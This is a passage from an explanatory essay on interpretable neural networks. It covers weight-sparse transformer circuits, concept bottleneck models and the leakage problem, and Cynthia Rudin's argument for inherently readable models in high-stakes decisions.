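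To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average activity. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

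The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Each step can be understood. Freezing everything outside the circuits does little harm to performance on the tasks, while removing the circuits ruins it.

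Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close only one bracket where two are needed. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A description of the circuit that was merely plausible probably would not have predicted the error.

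The researchers studied three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In more complex tasks, some neurons still served several functions. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. This is possible because the search looks for any small part of the model that does the task, and that part may work differently when the rest of the model is active. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test.

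*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time, so it doesn't depend on that search. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a comment from the sparse-circuits project, calls this a "terrible cost". In return,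 researchers can be sure that the model has few connections and no interference weights.

Making the model sparser while keeping the number of neurons fixed shrank the circuits but raised the loss. Adding neurons without adding nonzero weights shrank the circuits and lowered the loss. A wider network can therefore be easier to read if each neuron has few connections, which supports the view that density affects readability separately from size.

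Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, and both tests used models with only four layers.

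### Sending every answer through named concepts

Sparse training leaves researchers to find out what each neuron detects. A concept bottleneck model fixes the labels in advance. One part of the model turns the input into scores for a list of concepts that people have named, and a second part calculates the output from those scores alone:

concept scores = g(input)

output = f(concept scores)

The second part is often a single weighted sum. The lender could require its network to score "heavy debt", "unstable income" and "recent missed payment", and to base the decision only on these three scores. A loan officer who saw a wrong score could correct it and recalculate the decision.

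Someone has to label the training examples with these concepts, and Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that the expert work involved has limited the use of such models. Newer versions get the concepts from a language model. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes one for images, in which a language model generates phrases and a second model, trained on both pictures and text, turns the image and each phrase into lists of numbers. The score for a concept is the similarity between the image's list and the phrase's list. Language models can make mistakes, so Li and Huai estimate how uncertain each machine-made label is and account for it in training.

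The scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose the lender's list includes both "heavy debt" and "high repayments", which nearly always go together. Two applicants have both, but live in different neighborhoods:

| Applicant | "Heavy debt" | "High repayments" | 50 × first score − 50 × second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | +1 |
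| Neighborhood 2 | 0.94 | 0.96 | −1 |

All four scores mean a clear yes, so the stated reasons are the same for both applicants. But the tiny differences between the scores encode the neighborhood, and the weights of 50 and −50 turn them into opposite decisions. Training on past decisions rewards this if the neighborhood helps to predict them.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference in this example, but in general the network could still encode information by giving a few wrong answers. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites work on leakage in models with yes-or-no concepts. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) cites a 2022 paper by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez on reducing leakage. It also cites later attempts to measure leakage.

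Even without leakage, a prediction can be traced back only as far as the concepts. If a model scores an X-ray 0.9 for "fluid in the lung", a doctor can see how the score affected the diagnosis, but the network that produced the score is as hard to explain as any other.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) builds a layer of this kind into language models, with individual neurons trained to represent particular concepts. One version classifies text and has handled datasets of more than 500,000 examples without using another language model to label each one. Another version generates text, which is much harder to do with named concepts alone, because a short list can be enough to tell a good review from a bad one, but no list covers everything a writer might need. Designers can add a side channel for unnamed information, which helps accuracy, but the named concepts then no longer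 account for the whole output.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that explaining black box models used for such decisions is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause serious harm. Rudin thinks developers should instead build models that people can interpret from the start, including in criminal justice, health care and computer vision.

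*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case. Machine learning grew up around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online ads, where an occasional mistake does little harm. In a high-stakes decision, a single mistake may be unacceptable. The article expresses doubt that such decisions ever require a black box, and criticizes most developers for never trying to build a readable model. The goal is a readable model that is as accurate as the black box.

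The argument is strongest for cases like the lender's, where the data already come in named columns. If the lender's short tree predicted as well as the network, the lender would have little reason to use the network and then try to explain it.

Photographs and text are different because each raw input means little by itself. A decision tree that tested the brightness of the 4,012th pixel to detect a cat would be short and faithful, but it wouldn't be intelligible, and it would fail if the cat moved. Hidden layers can turn pixels into features such as ears and fur, and concept bottlenecks and sparse models are attempts to keep that ability while making the steps readable. So far, concept bottlenecks make the model depend on a list of concepts that may be incomplete, and sparse models need many times more computation. Readable models therefore can't yet replace the largest language models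 without losing ability. This doesn't refute Rudin, who could reply that lenders and courts seldom need a model with such broad abilities.

### What the loss leaves open

The two formulas for the V show why ordinary training doesn't favor readable networks. When their weights are all 1, both fit the data perfectly, so every slope is zero and gradient descent won't move a network from the second formula to the first. Lehman and Stanley argue that unified solutions are rare among those that fit the data, so training from random weights will usually end in a different one.

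Gradient descent can still find more readable solutions when something else rules out or penalizes the alternatives. Sparse models, concept bottlenecks, the butterfly networks with the extra penalty and the rebuilt InceptionV1 with its readable last layer all learned by gradient descent. An ordinary network's steps are therefore hard to read less because of gradient descent than because the architecture and the loss allow many solutions. Replacing backpropagation wouldn't be enough, since recursive feature machines, which don't use it, also learn which inputs matter without anyone naming them.

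None of these changes makes the history of the weights easier to trace. Each of the nine connections in the quotation-mark circuit still got its strength from a long series of small updates. The history of Picbreeder's skull is easier to trace because the site's records include the skull's ancestors. They show that left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th rounds of selection, long before anything looked like a skull, but they don't show why the visitors who chose those pictures liked them.
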